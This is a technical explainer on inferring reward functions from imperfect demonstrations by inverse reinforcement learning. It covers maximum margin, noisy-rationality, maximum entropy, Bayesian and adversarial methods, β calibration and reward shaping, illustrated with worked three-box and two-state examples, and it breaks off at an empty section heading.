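# Inferring a task's reward from suboptimal demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

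## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring which reward an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm uses trial and error to find the behaviour that collects the most reward. Reinforcement learning suits chess well because the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows quite what reward to write down for scrambling an egg, but plenty of people can show a robot how to do it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes the egg example from earlier work on robots.

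People slip, misjudge and plan badly when they demonstrate a task, so an observer has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect the goal and which are errors.

### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the problem describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

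A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) and so on. The value V^π(s) is the average return from starting in s and following π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a first and following π after that. A star marks the best achievable versions, V⋆ and Q⋆, which satisfy the Bellman equation:

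Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′)

Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. An optimal demonstrator picks the action with the highest Q⋆ in every state. The regret of any other policy π is V⋆ − V^π, the return it loses relative to the optimal policy.

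Choices depend on Q-values, which the reward only partly determines. A driver who turns away from the destination to reach a motorway accepts a bad step for the sake of later ones. To infer a reward from that turn, an observer has to know where the roads go and how far ahead the driver plans.

### The problem turned round

According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem, called inverse optimal control, in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 1998. In his version, an observer must find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given records of what the agent did in varied circumstances and what it could sense, and a model of its surroundings and body.

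Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) framed the problem using Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer knows everything about the process except the reward r. In the easier cases the observer also knows the demonstrator's whole policy, but in the realistic case the observer has only a finite set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour was optimal and still found that a large set of rewards fits it.

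Later definitions loosen the assumption of optimality. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward function that "best explains" the observed behaviour. A reward explains behaviour only together with an account of how the demonstrator chooses actions given that reward. This account is called the demonstrator model (some papers call it a planner), and the simplest one assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally.

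Arora and Doshi also discuss how to judge whether an inference succeeded when the true reward is known. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is misleading, because multiplying every reward by 10 changes the numbers but not the best policy. Counting the states in which the learned policy differs from the demonstrator's is also a poor measure, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the difference between the two policies' values under the true reward. When the demonstrator is optimal, this difference is the learned policy's regret. When the demonstrator is flawed, the two measures differ, and regret is the better one because a learner can match a bad demonstrator perfectly and still do badly.

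### Three boxes

The running example is a demonstrator who repeatedly picks one of three boxes, a, b and c. The boxes' true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but the observer sees only the picks.

There is only one state, and a pick has no effect on what comes next. The Q-values of the boxes therefore differ by exactly as much as their rewards do, and the transition probabilities and discount factor don't affect these differences. An optimal demonstrator would always pick box a. Suppose this demonstrator makes 1,000 picks and chooses a 665 times, b 245 times and c 90 times. The average reward is 1.575 per pick, and the regret is 0.425 per pick.

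An optimal policy chooses only among actions that tie for best. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator is optimal must therefore conclude that all three boxes carry the same reward, since all three appear in the record. The observer then can't use the evidence that the demonstrator chose a far more often than the other two.

### Why look for a reward and not copy the behaviour

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the demonstrator's actions directly. Behaviour cloning does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrated action from the state. It is simple, needs no model of the environment, and is often the sensible choice when the demonstrator is skilled and the environment doesn't change. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually has to find a new policy each time it updates its estimate of the reward.

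However, a clone trained on the 1,000 picks also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. It will choose c about 9 per cent of the time and earn 1.575 on average, as the demonstrator did. An observer who infers that a is worth most can build a learner that chooses a every time and earns 2.

Cloning also has a weakness that appears even when the demonstrator is excellent. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how small prediction errors carry a cloned policy into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes more errors. The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAGGER. The robot runs its own policy, the demonstrator labels each state it reached with the action to take, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. This fixes the drift but not any flaws in the demonstrator's judgement, because the same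 person supplies the new labels.

Some methods infer a reward along the way but still end up copying the demonstrator. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, even though it may never find the demonstrator's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the discounted amounts of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the learner and demonstrator collect nearly equal amounts and the weights are bounded, their values are nearly equal whatever the weights are. This guarantee is strong when the demonstrator is good. In the boxes example, the natural features are just "picked a", "picked b" and "picked c", so matching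 them means reproducing the demonstrator's 665, 245 and 90 picks, and the learner gets 1.575 again. Doing better than the demonstrator requires an assumption about which picks were mistakes.

The other reason to recover a reward is that it still applies when circumstances change. If box a is removed, a clone that keeps its old proportions between the remaining boxes picks b about 73 per cent of the time and earns 0.73 on average, while a learner that knows b is worth more than c always picks b and earns 1. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing a few routes driven by a person. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction but doesn't learn what to do at junctions the person never reached. A robot that has inferred a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that weren't in the examples.

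Rawat and Rust report a more striking case, from a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk by matching a demonstrator's behaviour failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs, but a robot trained on an inferred reward found a new way to crawl. Economists also want estimates of preferences that still apply when conditions change. They have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the mathematics of the two fields has largely converged. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little about how people behave under lower taxes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would buy and sell cars under untried tax rates.

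The method also works at scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

If inverse reinforcement learning interprets a demonstrator's error as a preference, the learner will pursue that error more consistently than the demonstrator did. Whether the inferred reward carries over to a new environment also depends on which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations the method happens to select.

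### How demonstrations fall short

It matters a good deal what kind of mistake the demonstrator makes, because some kinds wash out with more data and others never do.

Random slips are the mildest kind of suboptimality, as when the demonstrator reaches for box a and knocks box b instead. As long as slips are rarer than successes, the intended box still appears most often in the record, and a longer record makes the ranking clearer. The counts above fit this pattern.

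Systematic biases shift choices in the same direction every time. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use a familiar example, hyperbolic discounting. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 typically wait for the larger sum, but a month later, when the choice is $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. A constant discount factor can't produce that reversal, because an extra day reduces a reward's value by the same fraction whenever it comes. Hyperbolic discounting produces it if, for example, we divide each sum by 1 + 0.2d, where d is the delay in days. The distant offers are then worth about 14.3 and 15.3, which favors waiting, but the near ones are worth 100 and 91.7, which favors taking the $100. Shah and colleagues put simulated agents with this bias on a grid of good and bad squares. A naive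 agent set out for the large reward, but came to a small one on the way and stayed there. A sophisticated agent foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous path around it. An optimal agent would take neither path, and an observer who assumed the naive agent was optimal would conclude that the small reward was its goal.

A demonstrator may also reason correctly from false beliefs about the world. On the same grid, an overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping sideways and walked along the edge of a region of penalties. An underconfident agent made a long detour around penalties it was unlikely to hit. Shah and colleagues also describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student wanted to finish on time but underestimated how long writing takes. An observer who instead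 attributes the behavior to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

Demonstrators can also fall short because their planning or skill is limited. The short-sighted agent on the grid went straight to the nearest reward because the best one lay beyond its planning horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists limited skill and constrained resources among the reasons why real demonstrations are suboptimal. It also lists corrupted data, where the record is faulty but the demonstrator may have made no mistake.

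Some demonstrations hardly attempt the task. Someone who cannot lift a crate may shove it a few centimetres towards a shelf to show where it belongs, and anyone watching understands. The shove achieves almost nothing, but it may convey the intended task as well as a full demonstration would.

Some apparent mistakes may also be optimal choices. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the randomness in people's choices to factors the observer cannot see. The demonstrator who sometimes takes b may have noticed that a was damp that morning. On this reading, every choice was optimal given information that was not recorded.

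In the box example, all of these can produce the same record, one that contains only b. The demonstrator may always take the nearest box, believe that somebody has swapped the contents of a and b, or be unable to open the lid of a. The demonstrator may also be pointing to a, which stands behind b. Or, contrary to the set-up, b may really be the best box. Each explanation calls for a different correction, so an observer needs information beyond the picks to choose among them.

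### Three routes to the reward

The most common approach is to assume a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. For example, an observer might assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, and then look for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

Kim and colleagues take a stated upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses and keep every reward consistent with all the limits, without using a detailed model. For example, if a demonstrator always takes box b and loses at most 1 per pick, no other box can be worth more than b's value plus 1.

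An observer can also identify a demonstrator's errors in tasks with known rewards, then correct for the same errors in a new task. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on such tasks to predict how a demonstrator plans. Meta-learning extends this idea by training on a large number of tasks.

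## Fitting a reward by assuming the demonstrator chooses noisily

The earliest algorithms treated every demonstrated action as the best one available. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell turned that assumption into inequalities. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whichever action the demonstrator takes in state s. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a₁ to be optimal:

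Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), for every state s and action a

In words, no other action leads to better next states on average. The reward of s cancels because the demonstrator collects it whichever action it takes. For a fixed policy, V^π is a linear function of the rewards, so these inequalities are linear in the rewards, and a standard linear program can search for rewards that satisfy them.

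A reward of zero everywhere also makes the demonstrated actions optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that maximises the difference in value between the demonstrated actions and the next-best ones. They capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that favours zeros.

### What one mistake does

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal must assign equal value to every box the demonstrator picked, so one mistake distorts the estimate as much as hundreds would. If the demonstrator picks box a 999 times and box b once, the observer concludes that the two are worth the same, and another million picks of a would not change that conclusion.

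Ng and Russell had already met a related difficulty. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) explains that with a limited set of features, there may be no reward that makes the behaviour optimal, so their version for continuous states penalises violated inequalities instead of forbidding them.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees only performance about as good as the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator need not be optimal. The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the vector of feature weights, up to a fixed length, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below a small tolerance, at which point some mixture of the listed policies nearly matches the demonstrator's feature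 expectations.

The weights it ends with may mean very little, though. For the demonstrator who picked the boxes 665, 245 and 90 times, the list soon contains "always a", "always b" and "always c". The demonstrator's average reward is an average of the three boxes' weights, so it can't exceed the largest weight. The widest possible margin is therefore zero, and only equal weights achieve it. Gammelli and colleagues note more generally that the algorithm may return weights of zero when no reward makes a flawed demonstrator come out best.

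Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, allowed the demonstrator to fall short at a price. They choose weights w that keep ½‖w‖² plus a multiple of the average slack as small as possible, subject to this constraint for each demonstration:

w·f(demonstrated) + slack ≥ w·f(other) + loss(other), for every other policy

Here f gives a policy's feature totals. The loss measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the states it visits that the demonstrator did not. The demonstration must therefore earn more reward than any other policy by a margin that grows with how different that policy is. The slack is the amount by which the demonstration falls short of this margin, so a mistake by the demonstrator adds a penalty but does not ruin the solution.

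To find the weights, their algorithm plans the best route with the loss added to the rewards, compares that route's features with the demonstrated ones, and shifts w towards the demonstration. They tested it on satellite images. From one example route along a road, it learned to follow roads in a different region, and from one route through woodland, it learned to plan routes hidden among trees.

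We can apply the method to the boxes by treating each pick as a separate demonstration and assigning a loss of 1 to any other box. If the penalty on w is light and every unit of slack is penalised equally, the solution puts the reward for a exactly 1 above the rewards for b and c. It ranks a first but ties b and c, although the demonstrator chose b nearly three times as often as c. The gap of 1 comes from the loss we chose and would be the same if the demonstrator had picked box a 900 times. Ratliff and colleagues would not consider this a defect, because they wanted to reproduce behaviour and took no position on whether a real reward lay behind it. An observer who wants to recover the reward needs some assumption about how often people make mistakes that lose little reward and how often they make mistakes that lose a lot.

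### The noisy-rationality formula

The usual assumption is noisy rationality:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in s. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal policy. Dividing one action's probability by another's gives a simpler expression:

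π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp(β [Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b)])

With β = 1, each extra unit of lost value makes an action about 2.7 times less likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) notes that the formula is widely used in psychology and in economics, where it goes back to Duncan Luce's 1959 work.

The formula allows for mistakes but relies on strong assumptions about them. The demonstrator's choices must depend on the true values of the actions, mistakes must be independent of one another, and mistakes that lose more value must be rarer. Someone who always takes the nearest box, whatever it holds, does not fit these assumptions.

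### The three boxes again

With β = 1, the formula turns the boxes' rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of e² = 7.39, e = 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total of 11.11 gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. These are the proportions in the demonstrator's 1,000 picks.

The observer can now run the calculation backwards. The logs of 665/245 and 245/90 are both 1.00, so a is worth 1 more than b, and b is worth 1 more than c. This gives only the differences between rewards, since rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same picks. With 1,000 picks, the standard errors on the two differences are about 0.07 and 0.12, and they shrink with more picks.

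The single slip no longer ruins the estimate either. An observer who sees the demonstrator choose a 999 times and b once estimates that the reward for a is log 999, or about 6.9, higher than the reward for b.

A perfect demonstrator would have taught the observer less. If all 1,000 picks are a, the observer learns that a is best but not whether b is better than c. The size of a's lead is also unclear, because a larger lead always makes the record more probable, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. The observer can learn about the other boxes from the flawed demonstrator's mistakes, provided that the observer has the right model of those mistakes.

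The estimates also depend on the assumed β. If the true β is 1, an observer who assumes β = 2 divides each log ratio by 2 and estimates gaps of 0.5, while one who assumes β = 0.5 estimates gaps of 2.

### Maximum entropy: scoring whole paths

The noisy-rationality formula scores one action at a time, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) scored whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A path ζ with feature totals f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, has reward θ·f_ζ, where θ is the vector of weights. They wanted to give every path a probability so that the average feature totals under these probabilities equal f̃, the average in the demonstrations.

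Many distributions satisfy that requirement. Ziebart and colleagues took the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). It is the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the features, so it adds no further preference for one path over another. Maximising the entropy with one Lagrange multiplier per feature gives

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers are the reward weights θ. Paths with equal rewards have equal probability, and better paths are exponentially more likely. There is no separate β because θ absorbs it.

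The observer then picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of a demonstrated path, and its gradient, are

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

The gradient is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the model. If the demonstrators drove more motorway miles than the current θ predicts, the weight on motorways should rise.

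The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so adding them up one by one is hopeless. Ziebart and colleagues replaced the sum over paths with a sum over states, weighted by how often the model expects to visit each one. The full loop is:

1. **Solve.** Work backwards from the end of the task. For each action a in each state s, compute Z_{s,a}, the total of exp(reward) over all ways of finishing that begin with a. Add these up over actions to get Z_s. The probability of a in s is Z_{s,a} / Z_s.
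2. **Predict.** Work forwards from the starting state with those probabilities, and count the expected visits to each state. Multiply the visits by the states' features to get the expected feature totals.
3. **Compare.** Subtract the expected totals from f̃.
4. **Update.** Move θ a small step in the direction of the difference, and return to the first step until the difference vanishes.

If actions have certain outcomes, L has no lesser peaks where the loop could get stuck.

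In the box example, a path is a single pick, and its features record which box was picked. Starting from θ = (0, 0, 0), the model predicts that each box gets a third of the picks. Subtracting these predicted shares from the demonstrated ones gives 0.332, −0.088 and −0.243. Adding these differences to θ in full raises the predicted share of a to 45 per cent and lowers that of c to 25 per cent. Further rounds bring θ to about (1, 0, −1), where the gaps between successive values are again 1.

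At that point the model's choices only match the demonstrator's. To do better, the learner has to discard the fitted choice probabilities, keep the weights, and always take the box with the highest weight.

#### Paths against actions

For longer tasks, scoring paths gives different probabilities than scoring actions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, where routes 1 and 2 share their first road and route 3 starts on another. Their model scores whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third. A model that applies noisy rationality at each junction treats the two first roads as equally good, so it gives route 3 a probability of one half and routes 1 and 2 a quarter each.

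If drivers use the routes equally, two thirds of them take the shared first road. An observer using the junction-by-junction model would infer that this road leads to a higher reward, by log 2 (about 0.7) at β = 1. If drivers instead choose at each junction, an observer using the path model would wrongly infer that the routes through the shared road are worse.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Their model's most likely route covered at least 90 per cent of the driver's actual route on 53.0 per cent of trips, compared with 50.4 per cent for the junction-by-junction model, 46.6 per cent for maximum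 margin planning and 43.1 per cent for a fastest-route rule. Path scoring therefore improved prediction, but only modestly over junction scoring. The test measured how well the models predicted the drivers' routes, and it couldn't show whether the fitted weights were correct because the drivers' true preferences were unknown.

#### When luck plays a part

The path formula goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 1, and a gamble gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 0.1, but the path model weights each action by its average exp(reward), which is about 221 for the gamble and 2.7 for the certain reward. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 99 per cent of the time. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation assumes randomness has little effect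 on behaviour.

A later version, maximum causal entropy, averages over luck before taking the exponential, and predicts the gamble 29 per cent of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the field at that time. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a soft version:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

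The demonstrator then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). In a one-step task such as the boxes, this is identical to noisy rationality. In longer tasks, Q⋆ is the value of an action if the demonstrator acts perfectly from the next step on, whereas the soft Q allows for later mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) justifies this allowance on the grounds that people with limited abilities tend to avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. For example, a walker who sometimes stumbles should keep away from a cliff edge even if the path along it is shorter. According to the same paper, most algorithms in the field assume that the demonstrator is optimal, is noisily rational or follows maximum causal entropy.

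### Bayesian inference: keeping every plausible reward

Maximum entropy methods return a single θ, even if the demonstrations are few and many rewards fit them almost equally well. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability for every reward. The observer starts with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function R before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the demonstrations D:

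P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q⋆(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b; R))]

Each factor in the product is the noisy-rationality formula for one demonstrated state-action pair. Multiplying the factors assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, so the model does not fit a demonstrator who is still learning the task. The prior can express what the observer knows about such tasks. For example, a prior that peaks at zero is sensible if most states probably carry no reward. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case in which the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is available. In this case, the observer uses a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, and reports only the most probable reward.

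For example, suppose the observer considers only three reward functions for the boxes (a, b, c), all equally likely at the start: (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The demonstrator picks a, a and b. With β = 1, these picks have probabilities 0.108, 0.040 and 0.002 under the three reward functions. Dividing each by their total gives posterior probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. For a fixed policy π, the value V^π is a linear function of the reward, so the average of V^π over the posterior equals the value of π under the mean reward. Regret is V⋆ − V^π, and V⋆ does not depend on π, so minimising expected regret means maximising V^π under the mean reward.

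In the example, the mean rewards are 1.71 for a, 1.27 for b and 0.03 for c, so the learner should take a. The expected regret is 0.29 for a and 0.73 for b. The learner can plan once with the mean reward instead of weighing each candidate reward separately.

The theorem is about average regret, but a cautious designer may care more about bad cases. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared planning for the average with planning for bad cases on 100 random grids, with at most 25 demonstrated steps on each. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. With the most accurate posterior available, planning for the mean reward scored 75.4 under the true reward. Planning for the worst tenth of the posterior scored 75.8, and raised the average return in that worst tenth only from 59.9 to 62.1.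 The policy that is optimal under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth, because it crosses squares that the demonstrations had not covered and that the observer could not rule out as harmful.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on demonstrators who did not choose actions according to the formula. Some were reinforcement learners stopped before they had finished learning, and others planned slightly too few steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The formula can therefore be useful even when it only roughly describes how the demonstrator chooses, at least when the demonstrator is close to optimal.

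#### The cost of computing the posterior

The posterior usually has no closed form, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the possible rewards in small random steps and spends more time among the probable ones. Each step requires Q⋆ for a new reward, which would normally mean solving the planning problem again. PolicyWalk saves work by keeping the current optimal policy and revising it only when a new reward makes some other action better.

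That was still too slow for large tasks. As Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, point out, finding Q⋆ for a single reward in a video game can take hours or days, and sampling needs a very large number of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem by working in the other direction. They infer a distribution over Q-values directly from the picks, then get the reward in one step by rearranging the Bellman equation:

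r(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′)

The method learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels. It averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that gives no measure of uncertainty. On the small grids, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The intervals from an earlier fast method were far too confident, containing the true reward only 52 per cent of the time.

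### Adversarial methods

Another way to handle large tasks is to train two neural networks against each other. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced one such method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The other, the learner, gets reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues place GAIL among the methods that build on maximum entropy.

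GAIL returns a policy but not a usable reward. Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than give every pair a probability of one half, so a, b and c in the boxes example would all score the same.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues published a year later, does aim to return a reward. It fixes the form of the discriminator:

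D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the learner's policy and f is the function that the network learns. D can now equal one half only if exp(f) equals π. So when the learner matches the box demonstrator, f is log 0.665, log 0.245 and log 0.090, or −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and these values are still 1 apart. In longer tasks, f also includes the value of later states, so AIRL learns a separate potential-shaping term to absorb it. According to Brown and colleagues, Fu and colleagues proved that the reward must depend only on the state to be independent of how the environment works. The four-legged robot with two disabled legs learned to crawl using a reward from AIRL. AIRL still gives only one estimate and doesn't show how many other rewards would fit.

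### Choosing β

In practice the observer rarely knows β and can't infer it from the picks, because they determine only the product of β and the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every Q⋆ by 10, so also dividing β by 10 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, rewards of (2, 1, 0) with β = 1, (1, 0.5, 0) with β = 2 and (20, 10, 0) with β = 0.1 all predict shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. Observing more picks or more states doesn't remove this ambiguity.

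Often this is harmless, because the learner only maximises the inferred reward and its scale makes no difference. The scale matters when the learner must weigh the reward against something of known size. Suppose opening box a carries a penalty 0.75 larger than opening box b. The true reward in a is 1 higher, so the learner should open a. If the observer assumed β = 2 and inferred a gap of only 0.5, the learner opens b and loses 0.25 each time. A prior also fixes a scale, because it makes some sizes of reward more probable than others.

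*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers people's judgements of options, describes setting β to 1 as the common assumption. It also cites experiments in which estimating β improved the learned reward, but the estimate requires a calibration task with a known reward. For the boxes, knowing that a is worth exactly 2 more than c would be enough to find β. The log of 665/90 is 2.00, so β would be 1.

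*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a procedure for choosing β in larger tasks. With the reward known, the researchers compute the noisily rational policy for each value of β and keep the value whose policy is closest to the demonstrator's. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the demonstrator's behaviour. The search is easy because only β varies. They tested the procedure on simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, whom no value of β describes exactly, so the chosen value is only the best available fit. Because demonstrators also differ in skill, some methods estimate a separate β for each.

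Without a calibration task the observer has to guess β, and a guess that is too high gives each slip too much weight. Suppose the observer is deciding between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the demonstrator's only pick so far is a slip to b. With β = 1, that pick favours the wrong reward by 2.7 to 1, and a few more picks will probably correct it. With β = 5, the ratio is 148 to 1. A low β makes the observer learn more slowly from good picks, but more demonstrations can make up for that.

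The survey describes a safeguard against slips that Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. They assumed that people follow the formula 90 per cent of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. Under this assumption, the slip at β = 5 favours the wrong reward by only about 24 to 1.

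## What demonstrations can determine when the demonstrator model is right

Suppose the observer has unlimited demonstrations and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, and the correct demonstrator model, including the value of β. Slips then do no harm, because the observer can work out the demonstrator's exact policy. Many reward functions could still have produced that policy under these assumptions, and together they make up the feasible reward set. The set is larger if the observer also has to infer how the demonstrator errs.

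### Constants, units and shaping

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal can never rule out a constant reward, because it makes every policy optimal. Nor can the observer tell a reward from a rescaled copy. A noisily rational demonstrator with a known β reveals more. If the reward were constant and every state had the same number of actions, this demonstrator would choose at random, so demonstrations that favor some actions over others rule out a constant reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the constant-reward example has left the false impression that no reward is ever identifiable. Knowing β also lets the observer determine the reward's scale. The observer still can't tell whether 5 has been added to every reward, but that addition wouldn't change behavior in any other environment either.

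That leaves potential shaping. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Shaping adds v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the discounted additions sum to v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + ⋯ = v(s₀), because each subtracted term cancels the next added one. This total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With only one state, as in the boxes example, v(s) − γv(s) is a constant, so shaping adds nothing new.

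### Stay or switch

Shaping starts to matter with two states, 0 and 1. The demonstrator can stay or switch, and both actions always work. The true reward is 0.2 for every step that ends in state 1 and 0 for every other step. The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1. Both states have the same value, because the demonstrator can reach either state in one step from wherever it is, so its choice depends only on the immediate rewards of 0.2 and 0. It ends each step in state 1 with probability e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1), or 55 per cent, whatever the discount factor.

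Shaping the reward with v = (0, 1) at a discount factor of 0.9 adds 0 for staying in state 0, −0.9 for switching to state 1, 0.1 for staying in state 1, and 1 for switching back to state 0. The four rewards become 0, −0.7, 0.3 and 1. Unlike the true reward, the new one penalises moving to state 1 and is highest for leaving it, but it produces the same behaviour. An agent that switches to state 1 receives 0.9 less immediately, but its future return from state 1 is higher by 1, which is 0.9 after discounting and cancels the loss.

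At a discount factor of 0.5 the future gain is worth only 0.5, so 0.4 of the loss remains. Splitting the shaping term shows where it goes:

v(s) − 0.9 v(s′) = [v(s) − 0.5 v(s′)] − 0.4 v(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping for a discount factor of 0.5, so it has no effect. The rest is a penalty of 0.4 on every step that ends in state 1. This outweighs the true bonus of 0.2, so an agent with the false reward would end only 45 per cent of its steps in state 1. The real demonstrator, at the same discount factor, ends 55 per cent of its steps there, so an observer who sees this can reject the false reward. A learner that optimised the false reward with a discount factor of 0.5 would go to state 0, stay there and never collect the bonus again.

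### Every reward that fits

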